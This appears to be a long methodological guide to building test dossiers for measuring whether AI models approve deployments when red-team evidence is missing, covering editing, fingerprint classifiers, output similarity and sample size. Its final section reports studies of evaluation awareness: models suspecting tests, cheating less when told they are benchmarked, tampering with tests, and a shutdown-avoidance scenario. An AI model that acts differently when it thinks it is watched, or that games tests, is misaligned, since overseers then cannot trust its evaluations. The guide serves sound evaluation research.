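A request for a short passage can also return no passage at all. For one of Bommarito's models, 14.6% of calls returned reasoning but no document, mostly when the requested text was short. The remedy was a larger output allowance. Experimenters should check for empty passages before assembling the dossiers, because an empty slot would create a second gap.

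### Hand edits

Suppose a writing model returns this for the chest-pain entry:

> The caller reported chest tightness, and the assistant proposed too low a priority level. The dispatcher corrected the level before an ambulance left.

The tightness is a harmless invention, but "before an ambulance left" implies that the error had no consequences, and the fact sheet does not support that. An editor removes both additions. The finished entry, which is identical in the two versions, reads:

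> On 14 April, a caller reported chest pain, and the assistant proposed too low a priority level. The dispatcher corrected it. The cause is unknown, and the incident is still open.

The card paragraph needs no corrections. In the gap version it reads:

> On calls from the service's own archive, the assistant chose the same priority level as a senior dispatcher 91% of the time, and 84% when the line was noisy. A dispatcher can overrule the assistant.

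The complete version opens with the human-written red-team passage (facts 1 and 2) and is otherwise the same, word for word.

For each change, the editor records the brief, the writing model, the old and new wording, and the reason. This record matters when the experimenters compare writing models, because if one model's passages needed forty corrections and another's needed five, the first model's dossiers contain more of the editor's prose. The editor should make all corrections in the shared text before the script copies it, because polishing the assembled versions separately will bring back the differences that the design is meant to prevent.

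Software can do part of the cleaning, but using it needs some care. In the pipeline from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model removes placeholders, comments about the document itself and hedging. Removing hedging would damage a dossier, because "cause unknown" is one of its facts. Simple searches for giveaway phrases can also flag far too many documents. Bommarito's first check for documents that stated their own catalogue labels flagged 15–20% of all documents, mostly in error. A narrower version flagged 2.48% of the older documents and under 0.5% of the newer ones.

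### Model-written, hybrid and human dossiers

| | Fully model-written | Hybrid | Fully human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Weak, since any sentence can change between versions | Strong, since only the gap passage changes | Strong if the writers reuse the shared text |
| Realism | Fluent, but often too tidy | Depends mainly on the skeleton | Potentially the best, if the writers know real safety documents |
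| Variety | Wide in topic, narrow in style | Limited by the number of skeletons | Depends on the number of writers |
| Main cost | Checking | Writing the skeleton | Writing everything |

Human writing is not always cleaner than model writing. The human-written questions in the Anthropic dataset, for example, had identical endings. Gill and colleagues note that crowdworkers trying to maximise their hourly pay tend to reuse patterns, and that the human writers in their comparison sometimes interpreted the guidelines differently or added flourishes.

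This rough estimate of working hours assumes 50 briefs, sixteen paragraphs per dossier, 20 minutes to write a paragraph and 3 minutes to check one that a model wrote. Human writers need about 267 hours to write the 800 shared paragraphs. Free drafting with three models produces 4,800 paragraphs, because the two versions share no paragraphs, and checking them takes 240 hours. If six paragraphs of each hybrid dossier contain a model-written passage, checking the 900 passages takes 45 hours, and writing the skeleton and the fifty gap passages adds about 22 hours. All three methods also need fact sheets.

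These figures depend on the assumptions, but free drafting clearly saves less labour than it appears to. While refining their prompts, Gill and colleagues had to evaluate 421 generated questions and 926 edited passages by hand. They also found that small trials can mislead, as one prompt produced 16 valid questions out of 16 but did less well in a larger sample.

The hybrid is usually the best choice for measuring a gap effect. It is also useful to include a small set written entirely by humans, to check whether the effect appears without model-written text.

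### Faults of templates

Replacing a model's prose with a person's brings in that person's habits. Someone who always puts the weakest result in a subordinate clause will do so in all 50 dossiers, which may increase approvals. The simplest precaution is to have two or three people write separate skeletons. Every writing model should fill each skeleton equally often, so that no model's results depend on one person's style.

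Templates also make a set of dossiers less informative than its size suggests. SAFE has 900 combinations of conditions, but they rest on fixed briefing material for five fields, including healthcare and drug discovery. Similarly, 50 dossiers from one template share most of their sentences, and one badly worded sentence could affect all of them. Roig reduced repetition by varying the order of sections, the standard wording and the formality of the language. Experimenters can do this too, provided both versions of a dossier get the same variant.

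The joins between human and model prose may also be visible. *Segmenting Human-LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* (2026) looks for the points where authorship changes, and *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human--LLM Coauthored Text* (2026) scores the text token by token. It is not known how an approving model reacts to a join. Joins in the shared text do little harm because both versions have them, but a join next to the gap passage is worse because it would disappear with the passage. The ambulance card therefore has fixed human-written text directly after the gap passage.

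Finally, the approving model may recognise real sentences left in a skeleton. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) tested models as reviewers of conference papers. Claude Opus 5.5 named the first author of 27 already-decided papers from their titles alone, without a mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 decided papers that it said it recognised, when about 5 acceptances were expected. A model that recognises a passage from a published system card may know that the company released the system, and approve for that reason.

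Experimenters can test whether the approving model recognises a skeleton passage by showing it the passage in a fresh conversation and asking where it comes from. This test needs a control, because Opus 4.6 also said it recognised papers that first appeared months after its own release. Guo's memory test mixed 20 invented titles with the real ones, and newly written passages can serve as the control for dossiers. Experimenters should rewrite any passage whose source the model correctly names.

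### Gaps made by rewriting

Some experimenters start with a finished dossier, perhaps from another research group, and ask a model to rewrite it without the red-team evidence. The model may also fix the grammar, shorten sentences or make the tone calmer. Comparing the original with the rewrite then mixes the effect of removing the evidence with that of these accidental changes. The model also adds its own style, and much of the original writer's style may remain.

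If the evidence is all in one place, the rewrite can be confined to that passage. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) separates the part of a sentence to be changed from the text on either side, and lets the model replace only that part. Another option is to rewrite both versions. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), models rewrote each research paper in opposite rhetorical directions from the same baseline while preserving the reported values, so every variant had gone through one rewrite.

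Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) offer a more general correction in *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators). They developed it for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, to measure how much an attribute such as length or positive sentiment changes the score. They rewrite every text twice, first to reverse the attribute and then to restore it, and compare the two rewrites.

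Let R(*y*) be the score of text *y*, and let Re(*y*, *w*) be a rewrite of *y* with the attribute present (*w* = 1) or absent (*w* = 0). For a text that originally has the attribute, the estimated effect is:

δ = R(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − R(Re(*y*, 0))

For a text that originally lacks it:

δ = R(Re(*y*, 1)) − R(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0))

The estimated effect of the attribute is the average of δ over all the texts. Both texts in each comparison have gone through the rewriting model, so the changes it makes regardless of the attribute should cancel.

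The paper illustrates this with an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review begins with a vowel. The researchers added spelling mistakes only to reviews that began with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel but not the mistakes, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore gives the false impression that the vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points (−7.6 − (−5.6)), while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. As the researchers added more mistakes across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

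For dossiers, R is the approval rate. Suppose a model approves the original ambulance dossier in 80% of runs, the version rewritten without red-team evidence in 58%, and the version with the evidence restored in 88%. The single rewrite gives a gap effect of 22 points (80 − 58) and the double rewrite gives 30 (88 − 58), because the rewriting model's polish raised approval by 8 points in both rewritten versions. The second rewrite adds little cost, since Reber and colleagues spent about $60 rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice.

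### Why restoring evidence needs the fact sheet

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. The first, symmetry, is that the accidental changes come from the same distribution whether the model adds or removes the attribute. The second, additivity, is that those changes raise or lower the score by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present.

Additivity is questionable for approval rates. When approval of the complete version is already close to 100%, polish can't raise it as much as it can raise approval of the gap version.

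The bigger problem is that the rewriting model can delete the red-team results without new facts but can't restore them accurately. The text it receives doesn't include the nine days, the 240 attempts or the seven successes, so it has to invent something, and might write that outside experts "found no serious weaknesses". If this invented finding raises approval of the restored version from 88% to 94%, it inflates the estimated gap effect from 30 to 36 points.

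Adding something to a text can be easier or harder than removing it, even when the edit involves no facts. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had GPT-5-mini add or remove traits in 50 pairs of responses, and scored each edit from 1 to 10 on how well it left the rest of the response unchanged. With plain instructions, additions scored 9.38 and removals 7.97. The scores rose to 9.60 and 9.32 when the procedure also screened out unsuitable traits and pointed the model to the exact words that expressed each trait. GPT-5-mini was grading its own edits, but a second model gave a similar pattern. Removal was harder here, probably because a trait such as a friendly tone can be spread throughout a response. Specific test results, by contrast, are likely to be harder to add back than to delete.

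The experimenters should therefore supply facts 1 and 2 from the fact sheet for the second rewrite and say where they belong. A better option is to have a script insert the original red-team passage word for word, then have the model rewrite only the surrounding text. Either way, the experimenters should check both rewritten versions against the fact sheet claim by claim, as they would a freely drafted dossier.

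A third rewrite, which removes the evidence again, can test whether the accidental changes are stable. If the approving model accepts the first version without the evidence in 58% of runs and the new one in 66%, each rewrite is probably adding more polish, and the double rewrite has not cancelled that effect. Dossiers built from a skeleton don't need these rewrites, because a script can delete the passage without changing any other words.

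## Measuring style fingerprints and repetition in a finished set

Even a hybrid dossier contains sentences written by a model, and those sentences may reveal which model wrote them. The regularities of wording, structure and format that identify the model are its *style fingerprint*. A finished set can also be repetitive, with fifty dossiers covering far fewer than fifty different cases. Experimenters can measure both the fingerprint and the repetition before they show any dossiers to an approving model.

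### How attribution classifiers work

Researchers look for fingerprints with an *attribution classifier*. They give several models the same prompts, label each answer with the model that wrote it, train a classifier on most of the answers, and test how accurately it identifies which model wrote each of the rest. If the models all wrote alike, the classifier could only guess, so accuracy above chance measures how distinguishable they are.

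Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which model wrote an answer, using 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It was right for 97.1% of the answers it had not seen, where guessing would give 20%. For four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, where guessing would give 25%.

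They then altered the answers in various ways to find out where the fingerprint was.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| The words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| The formatting alone, with the text replaced by a placeholder | 73.1% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |
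| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice alone was nearly enough to tell the models apart. Claude used "the", "and" and "of" much less often than the other models, and GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "overall". Some of these habits, such as opening with "Certainly!", are specific to chat, so part of the 97.1% accuracy would not carry over to dossiers.

Format instructions did little to hide which model wrote a text. For four small open models, a 100-word limit lowered a classifier's accuracy at identifying the writer from 96.3% to 93.0%, and a ban on lists, bold text and other formatting lowered it to 91.4%. Sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words, had almost no detectable effect. When Sun and colleagues tested whether a classifier could distinguish two sampling methods used with the same model, it was right at most 59.6% of the time, with chance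 at 50%. Raising one model's temperature is therefore no substitute for using a second model.

### Eight model families

A study from October 2026 separates the parts of the fingerprint more carefully. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, collected answers to 799 prompts from one model in each of eight families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT. They measured four groups of features:

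- *Layout* covers 25 counts and ratios, including the number of paragraphs, headings, bullet points and commas.
- *Function words and grammar* covers the variety of the vocabulary, the share of pronouns, modal verbs and connectives, and the order of parts of speech.
- *Word choice* covers the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of characters.
- *Meaning* is an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that places texts with similar content close together.

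They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each feature a weight, on each of the four groups and on all four combined. They repeated the test on two altered versions of the text. For the stripped version, they removed up to 15 words from each end of an answer, then all formatting, capitals and punctuation. For the paraphrased version, GPT-4o mini rewrote the whole answer. Random guessing among the eight candidates would be right 12.5% of the time.

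| Features | Raw | Stripped | Paraphrased | Paraphrased and stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 52.4% | 25.6% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Function words and grammar | 60.7% | 49.6% | 53.3% | 41.8% |
| Word choice | 80.1% | 67.8% | 68.2% | 53.9% |
| Meaning | 66.0% | 50.9% | 57.8% | 41.9% |
| All four combined | 81.4% | 67.0% | 71.9% | 55.9% |

Word choice accounts for most of the result, and the other three groups add only 1.3 points on raw text. The embeddings used to measure meaning must also capture style, because stripping lowers their accuracy by 15 points while removing very little content.

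Paraphrasing hid the writer better here than in the earlier study, where the classifier still identified the writer with 91.4% accuracy. The classifiers may explain the difference. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 10,000 answers per writer, while Modarres and colleagues used a much simpler method with about 640 per writer. A low score from a simple classifier is weak evidence that a fingerprint is gone. Paraphrasing is a poor remedy for dossiers because it leaves much of the fingerprint in place and the paraphrasing model may change the facts.

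Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. When choosing between two models, where chance is 50%, the combined features identified the correct one 61% to 72% of the time for pairs of Llama models, 79% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, 83% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 94% for two releases of Mistral Small. Models trained to imitate a larger model could be told apart from it 75% to 99.6% of the time.

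Even two versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash gave 67%. If a developer updates a model while the experimenters are still drafting, the style may change partway through the set, so the experimenters should record the exact version and use it for every brief.

Accuracy also rises with the amount of text. In paraphrased and stripped answers, it was about 22% for 50 words from the beginning or middle, 27% for the last 50 words and 50% for the whole answer. One model-written sentence in a hybrid dossier is therefore weak evidence of its writer, though six such passages together are stronger evidence. Because the last 50 words were the most revealing of the short excerpts, closing sentences are worth examining closely, such as the promise of continued monitoring in the freely drafted ambulance card.

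### Writing from supplied facts

Most of these prompts left the models free to decide what to say. The facts in a dossier passage are fixed in advance, so the closest comparison is a set of 200 prompts that Modarres and colleagues designed to cover five tasks. They trained the classifier on their other prompts and tested it on these. It identified the writer of 95.3% of the arguments and pieces of advice, 87.8% of the stories and 84.7% of the explanations. Accuracy fell to 39.4% for texts that combined four supplied source notes and 35.9% for rewrites of a supplied passage.

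Combining source notes is very similar to drafting from a fact sheet. But the classifier was trained mainly on open-ended answers, and a model's habits in constrained writing may differ from its habits elsewhere, so it would be wrong to conclude that the writer of a text drafted from a fact sheet can be identified in only four cases out of ten.

A small correction to the embeddings also recovered much of the lost signal. For each prompt, the researchers averaged the embeddings of all eight answers and subtracted that average from each one:

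*e*′ = *e* − (average of *e* over all answers to the same prompt)

This correction removes what the answers share, which in constrained writing is nearly everything, and leaves the differences between writers. Accuracy from embeddings rose from 30.3% to 48.8% for rewrites and from 26.3% to 53.1% for combined notes. The correction requires every model's answer to the same prompt, so someone with a single text of unknown origin can't make it. Experimenters can make it because they have all the drafts of each brief.

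Recognition rates also varied widely between models. The classifier recognised all 40 of Claude Haiku 4.5's combined notes and 36 of Llama-4 Maverick's, but only six of GPT-4.1's and five of Gemma-4's. These counts don't include false attributions, so the classifier may have scored well on Claude and Llama because it named them too often.

*Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) found a much stronger fingerprint in constrained writing. Four commercial models and two open ones analysed 55 political statements under identical instructions, with the models' names removed. Dietrich trained a small language model to assign each analysis to one of the four commercial models or to an "unknown" class. It reached an F1 of 0.991 on statements absent from its training data. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false attributions. One identifying feature was GPT-5.2's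 frequent use of the phrase "not verifiable as stated".

An analysis leaves more freedom than a fact sheet does, so dossiers built from fixed facts probably fall somewhere between the two results. The main practical difference is that Dietrich's classifier was trained on the same kind of text it was tested on. An existing detector may miss a fingerprint in a set of dossiers, so experimenters who want to check for one should train a classifier on the dossiers themselves.

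Recent models can recognize some developers' writing without being trained for the task. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which AI had written it. The texts came from 34 models by 11 developers. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of the texts from the other eight. They usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude.

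An approving model may therefore recognise who drafted a dossier even without file names. The study asked directly about authorship and used freely written texts, so it does not show that a model recognises the writer of a few background sentences while deciding about an ambulance service. Still, experimenters can no longer assume that an unsigned dossier is anonymous.

### Testing one's own dossiers

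The following test uses the hybrid set from the previous section, with 50 briefs and three writing models.

1. Check that every writing model has filled every brief. If one model wrote all the medical dossiers and another all the banking ones, a classifier could name the writer from the topic. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), ordinary embeddings of model-written books clustered by genre. Fingerprints built from a separate model's word-by-word predictions clustered by writer.

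2. Take one copy of the shared text for each brief and writing model, which gives 150 texts. Leave out the gap passage. Using both versions of a dossier would only duplicate the text.

3. Make a second set that contains only the model-written passages. The human skeleton is the same for all three models and makes their differences harder to find.

4. Divide the briefs into five folds of ten, and keep all drafts of a brief in the same fold. Train on four folds, test on the fifth, and rotate.

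5. Train one logistic regression for each feature group and one for all four together. Choose the vocabulary from the training folds only, and subtract each brief's average from the embeddings.

6. Repeat the test after stripping the formatting, capitals and punctuation.

The rule about folds is easy to break because standard software splits texts at random. Dietrich found that five runs of one model on the same statement were 5.6 times as similar to each other as to the model's texts on other statements, so a classifier could recognise a near-copy of a training text. With about 220 training texts, F1 was 0.941 when runs of one statement appeared in both training and test data, and 0.866 when they were kept apart. The difference nearly disappeared from 440 texts upwards, but a set of 150 dossiers is small enough for the error to matter.

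With three writing models, guessing gives 33% accuracy. If the guesses were independent, 62 or more correct answers out of 150 (41%) would occur about 3% of the time. Shuffling the model names within each brief and retraining many times gives a more exact threshold, as it does for the masked-passage classifier.

The pattern across feature groups suggests what to do next.

| Result | Probable source | What to do |
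|---|---|---|
| Layout scores well, but only before stripping | Bold text, lists, punctuation | Apply one house format by script |
| Function words and grammar score well | Sentence habits | Shorten the model-written passages or use fewer of them |
| Word choice scores well | Favourite words and phrases | List the words with the largest weights and edit those that matter |
| Meaning scores well even after stripping | Different content, or style that the embedding records | Check the claims against the fact sheet again |

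The test is also worth running before and after hand editing. A drop in accuracy from 85% to 55% means the editor has removed much of the fingerprint, while a rise may mean the editor treated one model's passages differently from the others'.

Human-written dossiers need the same test. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) examined Hungarian legal reports all issued under one commissioner's name. Counts of three-character strings separated several of the staff members who drafted them, though others were hard to tell apart. So a set written by three people may have fingerprints as strong as those of a set written by three models.

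### Fingerprints and approvals

A style fingerprint can be detectable without affecting approvals. The classifier uses any feature that separates the writers, including the frequency of "the", and most of those features may not influence a deployment decision. In the Anthropic dataset, for example, human-written and model-written risk questions on matched topics drew similar answers, even though a classifier could still often tell them apart.

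A clue to the writer can also strongly affect approvals when a classifier's accuracy is low, because overall accuracy measures how many clues there are, not how much each one matters to the approving model. Suppose the three models write almost alike, so a classifier identifies the writer of only 45% of the dossiers, but one model ends some log entries with a reassuring "No patient was harmed". That sentence could raise approvals by 10 points while barely improving the classifier's score.

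The test is most useful for deciding where to look. Accuracy near chance is mildly reassuring, while high accuracy gives the experimenters a list of differences to remove or deliberately vary. To learn whether those differences affect approvals, the experimenters need to measure approval rates directly.

### The dispute over an "Artificial Hivemind"

Fingerprint studies emphasize the differences between models, while other research finds that models are too similar. Both can be true, since two models can describe the same incident in the same order and still differ in how often they write "however". Similarity is a risk for dossiers because a large set may contain little variety.

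The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had each model answer 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times per request. They converted the answers to embeddings and measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

Jiang and colleagues found that a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers called it a river, and a smaller group called it a weaver. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page. The researchers concluded that combining several models may not bring real diversity.

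The figures look striking next to the 0.1 to 0.2 similarity of randomly paired answers partly because most of those pairs answered different requests. An answer about a new religion has little in common with one about doubling the oxygen in the air, so almost any two answers to the same request would look similar by comparison. A revised version of the paper describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

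Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter comparison from the original study's data. They looked for pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They sorted the answers by idea, once by having a language model read them and once by clustering their embeddings.

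| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |

A similarity above 0.8 therefore does not prove that two texts say the same thing. In one of the original experiments, 61.2% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Some repetition remains under the stricter comparison, but much of the original effect came from the texts answering the same request.

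The reanalysis also counted the metaphors directly. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 new answers from 15 models and in 90.2% of the original answers. The weaver appeared in 3.3% of the original answers, so the data had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, with no real second cluster. Schaeffer and colleagues do not deny the concentration, but they object that nobody has measured how often people would write the same thing, and time as a river is a very old human metaphor.

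Their stricter comparison uses only model-written answers, so any style that all models share raises the similarity of pairs with different ideas and makes the remaining effect look smaller. Human answers would resolve this, but they are hard to get. The researchers ran a small pilot with crowdworkers and discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Asking for originality helps less than the variety in embeddings suggests. Five prompts that asked for creative or unexpected metaphors all made the embeddings more varied. With the strongest prompt, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. An experimenter who asks for "a varied incident log" may likewise get the same few incidents in new wording.

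Choosing a less heavily trained writing model may not help either. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found high similarity after just the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to follow instructions. They also got similar convergence from base models, which have had no such training, by prompting alone. Their similarity scores have the same baseline problem as those in the original study, but they also counted metaphors. Thirty training examples about other topics were enough to reveal a favourite image for four of the five topics tested. Writing variety into the fact sheets is safer.

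### A fair baseline for similarity

Drafts of the same brief are meant to be similar because they share a skeleton, a list of facts and a set of headings, so a similarity of 0.9 between two of them may be appropriate. The fair comparison is with dossiers that people wrote from the same briefs, fact sheets and skeleton.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) show in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* why human text is needed to set the scale. They gave 16 models the first 500 words of published texts and compared each continuation with what the human author had written next. They scored style on six dimensions, such as narrative against non-narrative. They first measured how much the style changed between the two parts of each human text, and found that the later parts were noticeably more informational and less personal on average. So they divided each model's shift by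 the ordinary variation in the human texts. Most models moved further towards informational prose, though some stayed very close to the original style.

For dossiers, ten briefs and three human writers per brief would give a usable baseline of 30 dossiers. The experimenters should watch the writers work or ask for their notes and drafts, given what happened in the crowdworker pilot. They then calculate the average similarity for pairs from the same brief and for pairs from different briefs. These are invented results:

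| Pairs compared | Model-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Same brief | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Different briefs | 0.74 | 0.61 |

The first row is less alarming than it looks, because the models exceed the human writers by only 0.03. The second row is more worrying, because dossiers about an ambulance service and a bank should have little in common beyond the skeleton, and the models made them much more alike than people did. Perhaps every log contains a misread address and a software update that fixed it.

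Because similarity scores are only a rough guide to ideas, it is worth counting the ideas as well. The experimenters can label the most serious incident in each log by type and calculate the effective number of types, the measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used for metaphors:

effective number = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of logs with each type of incident. If 50 model-written logs contain 40 misclassified inputs and 10 network failures, the effective number is 1.65. Five equally common types would give 5. If the fact sheets specify the incidents, any repetition in them must come from the fact sheets, which can easily happen if a model proposed the 50 fictional systems.

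### What repetition costs

Repetition makes a study look more precise than it is. Suppose an experimenter has 200 dossiers, consisting of 20 drafts of each of 10 briefs. All 20 drafts of the ambulance brief describe the same service and the same chest-pain call, so a model that approves one draft will probably approve the others. The 20 drafts therefore shouldn't be counted as 20 separate pieces of evidence about how the model treats missing safety reports.

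The *within-brief correlation*, ρ, expresses how strongly the decisions on drafts of one brief agree. At 0 they are no more alike than decisions on different briefs, and at 1 they are always the same. For *N* dossiers with *m* drafts per brief, the number of independent dossiers that would give the same precision is:

effective sample size = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With an assumed ρ of 0.3, this is 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 30. The next table uses the same total and ρ but spreads the dossiers over more briefs. The last column shows the approximate 95% margin of error for an approval rate of 50%.

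| Briefs | Drafts per brief | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 30 | ±18 points |
| 40 | 5 | 91 | ±10 points |
| 100 | 2 | 154 | ±8 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±7 points |

An experimenter who treats the 10-brief set as 200 independent dossiers would report a margin of error of 7 points when the true one is 18. Adding more drafts from the same briefs would hardly help, because 10 briefs with a correlation of 0.3 can never be equivalent to more than 10 / 0.3, or about 33, independent dossiers. Running each dossier a hundred times does not help either, because it only measures the decision on that dossier more exactly.

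Experimenters can estimate ρ from a pilot. With one decision per dossier, scored 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, an analysis of variance gives two figures: the mean square between briefs (MSB) and the mean square within them (MSW). Then:

ρ = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (*m* − 1) × MSW)

If MSB is 1.675 and MSW is 0.175 for 20 drafts per brief, ρ is 1.5 / 5, or 0.3. An estimate from only ten briefs is rough, so it makes sense to plan for a somewhat higher value. Cosine similarity between the texts can't replace this estimate, because two almost identical dossiers can get different verdicts if the case is borderline, and two very different dossiers can both be obvious refusals.

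Having several drafts per brief reduces the effective sample size less for the gap effect than for a single approval rate. A brief that is easy to approve raises approval of both versions, so part of the difference between briefs cancels. The remaining reduction depends on how similar the gap effects are among drafts of the same brief. If that correlation is 0.1, 200 pairs from 10 briefs give about as much information as 69 independent pairs, compared with 30 for a single approval rate. Using 40 briefs with five drafts each would raise the figure to 143. If the budget allows only 200 pairs, adding briefs is better than adding drafts, provided each brief has enough drafts to compare the writing models.

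## Checking whether the dossiers read as tests

Dossiers can be varied and almost free of style fingerprints but still look staged. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test. It matters even when the approving model has no preference for model-written text, because a model that takes the ambulance dossier for a test may decide differently from one that expects real ambulances to depend on its answer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that evaluation awareness can make evaluators overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use. More capable models are better at spotting synthetic data, and surroundings that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next, so a set of dossiers needs a fresh check with each new approving model.

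### How often models suspect a test

In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published results from its tests of unreleased models (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). That figure counts every run in which the model raised the possibility, whether or not it concluded that it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

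Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower because it counts only transcripts in which the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. Investigators use tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge model then scores whether the transcript meets this standard. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), 43% of audit transcripts did, up from 32–36% for three earlier models, but cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives almost no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

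### What suspicion does to a decision

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in similar real work. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models said they suspected a test in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

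Models' guesses about the purpose of a test seem to matter more than their suspicion that they are being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The real cases only roughly matched the test cases, but an experiment supports this explanation. Telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while naming the right or the wrong purpose moved their success rates substantially in opposite directions.

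At least one newer model may respond to a more general statement. In a quick and openly tentative test, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to a task on which models tend to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

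In the approval experiment, a model might guess that the researchers are testing whether it notices missing evidence. It would then refuse the gap version more often, and the gap effect would look larger than it is in ordinary use. If it guessed that they were testing for excessive caution, it might approve both versions, and the gap effect would look smaller. Two models could therefore show different gap effects only because they guessed differently.

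### The realism win rate

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, directly measures how easily a judge can tell tests made with Petri, an automated auditing tool, from real use. In Petri, an auditor model invents a situation for a target model and plays the user. The auditor normally has to make up the system prompt, the software tools and the code, so its position is close to that of a model drafting a dossier freely.

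The judge, another language model, reads one test transcript next to one transcript of real use. It knows that one of them is a test and has to say which looks more realistic. The researchers repeat this with many real transcripts and calculate:

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge picks the test as more realistic / all pairs

If the judge could not tell the audits from real transcripts, the rate would be about 50%. Kissane and colleagues used 25 real transcripts of the first author's own work with the coding assistant Claude Code, and 50 audits across five scenarios. In each scenario, the target had to make a program pass a test that no honest fix could satisfy, and the user told it not to change the tests.

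The average win rate was 4.6% when everything was invented and 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The researchers' analysis of the judge's reasoning in one scenario suggests why. With real materials, the judge was much less likely to call the test "too clean". It also cited unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often, but cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated setting to keep track of. Richer dossiers carry the same risk, because the log can contradict any detail added to the ambulance card.

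The added realism did not significantly change how often the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated by tampering with the tests. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic versions, but the error bars were wide. Realism may have little influence on this behaviour. Or, as the researchers suggest, a model may behave differently only when it is almost certain which situation it is in, and a win rate of 32.8% may be too low to produce that certainty. Either way, a better win rate for a set of dossiers does not by itself make the approval rates more accurate.

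In one high-stakes scenario, the target learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Adding real materials alone left the win rate near zero against a mixed set of real conversations, some of them harmful or strange. Making the scenario more detailed and realistic raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding real materials to that version raised it to 19.3%, so the obstacle was mostly the situation rather than the materials.

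### Order and pairing

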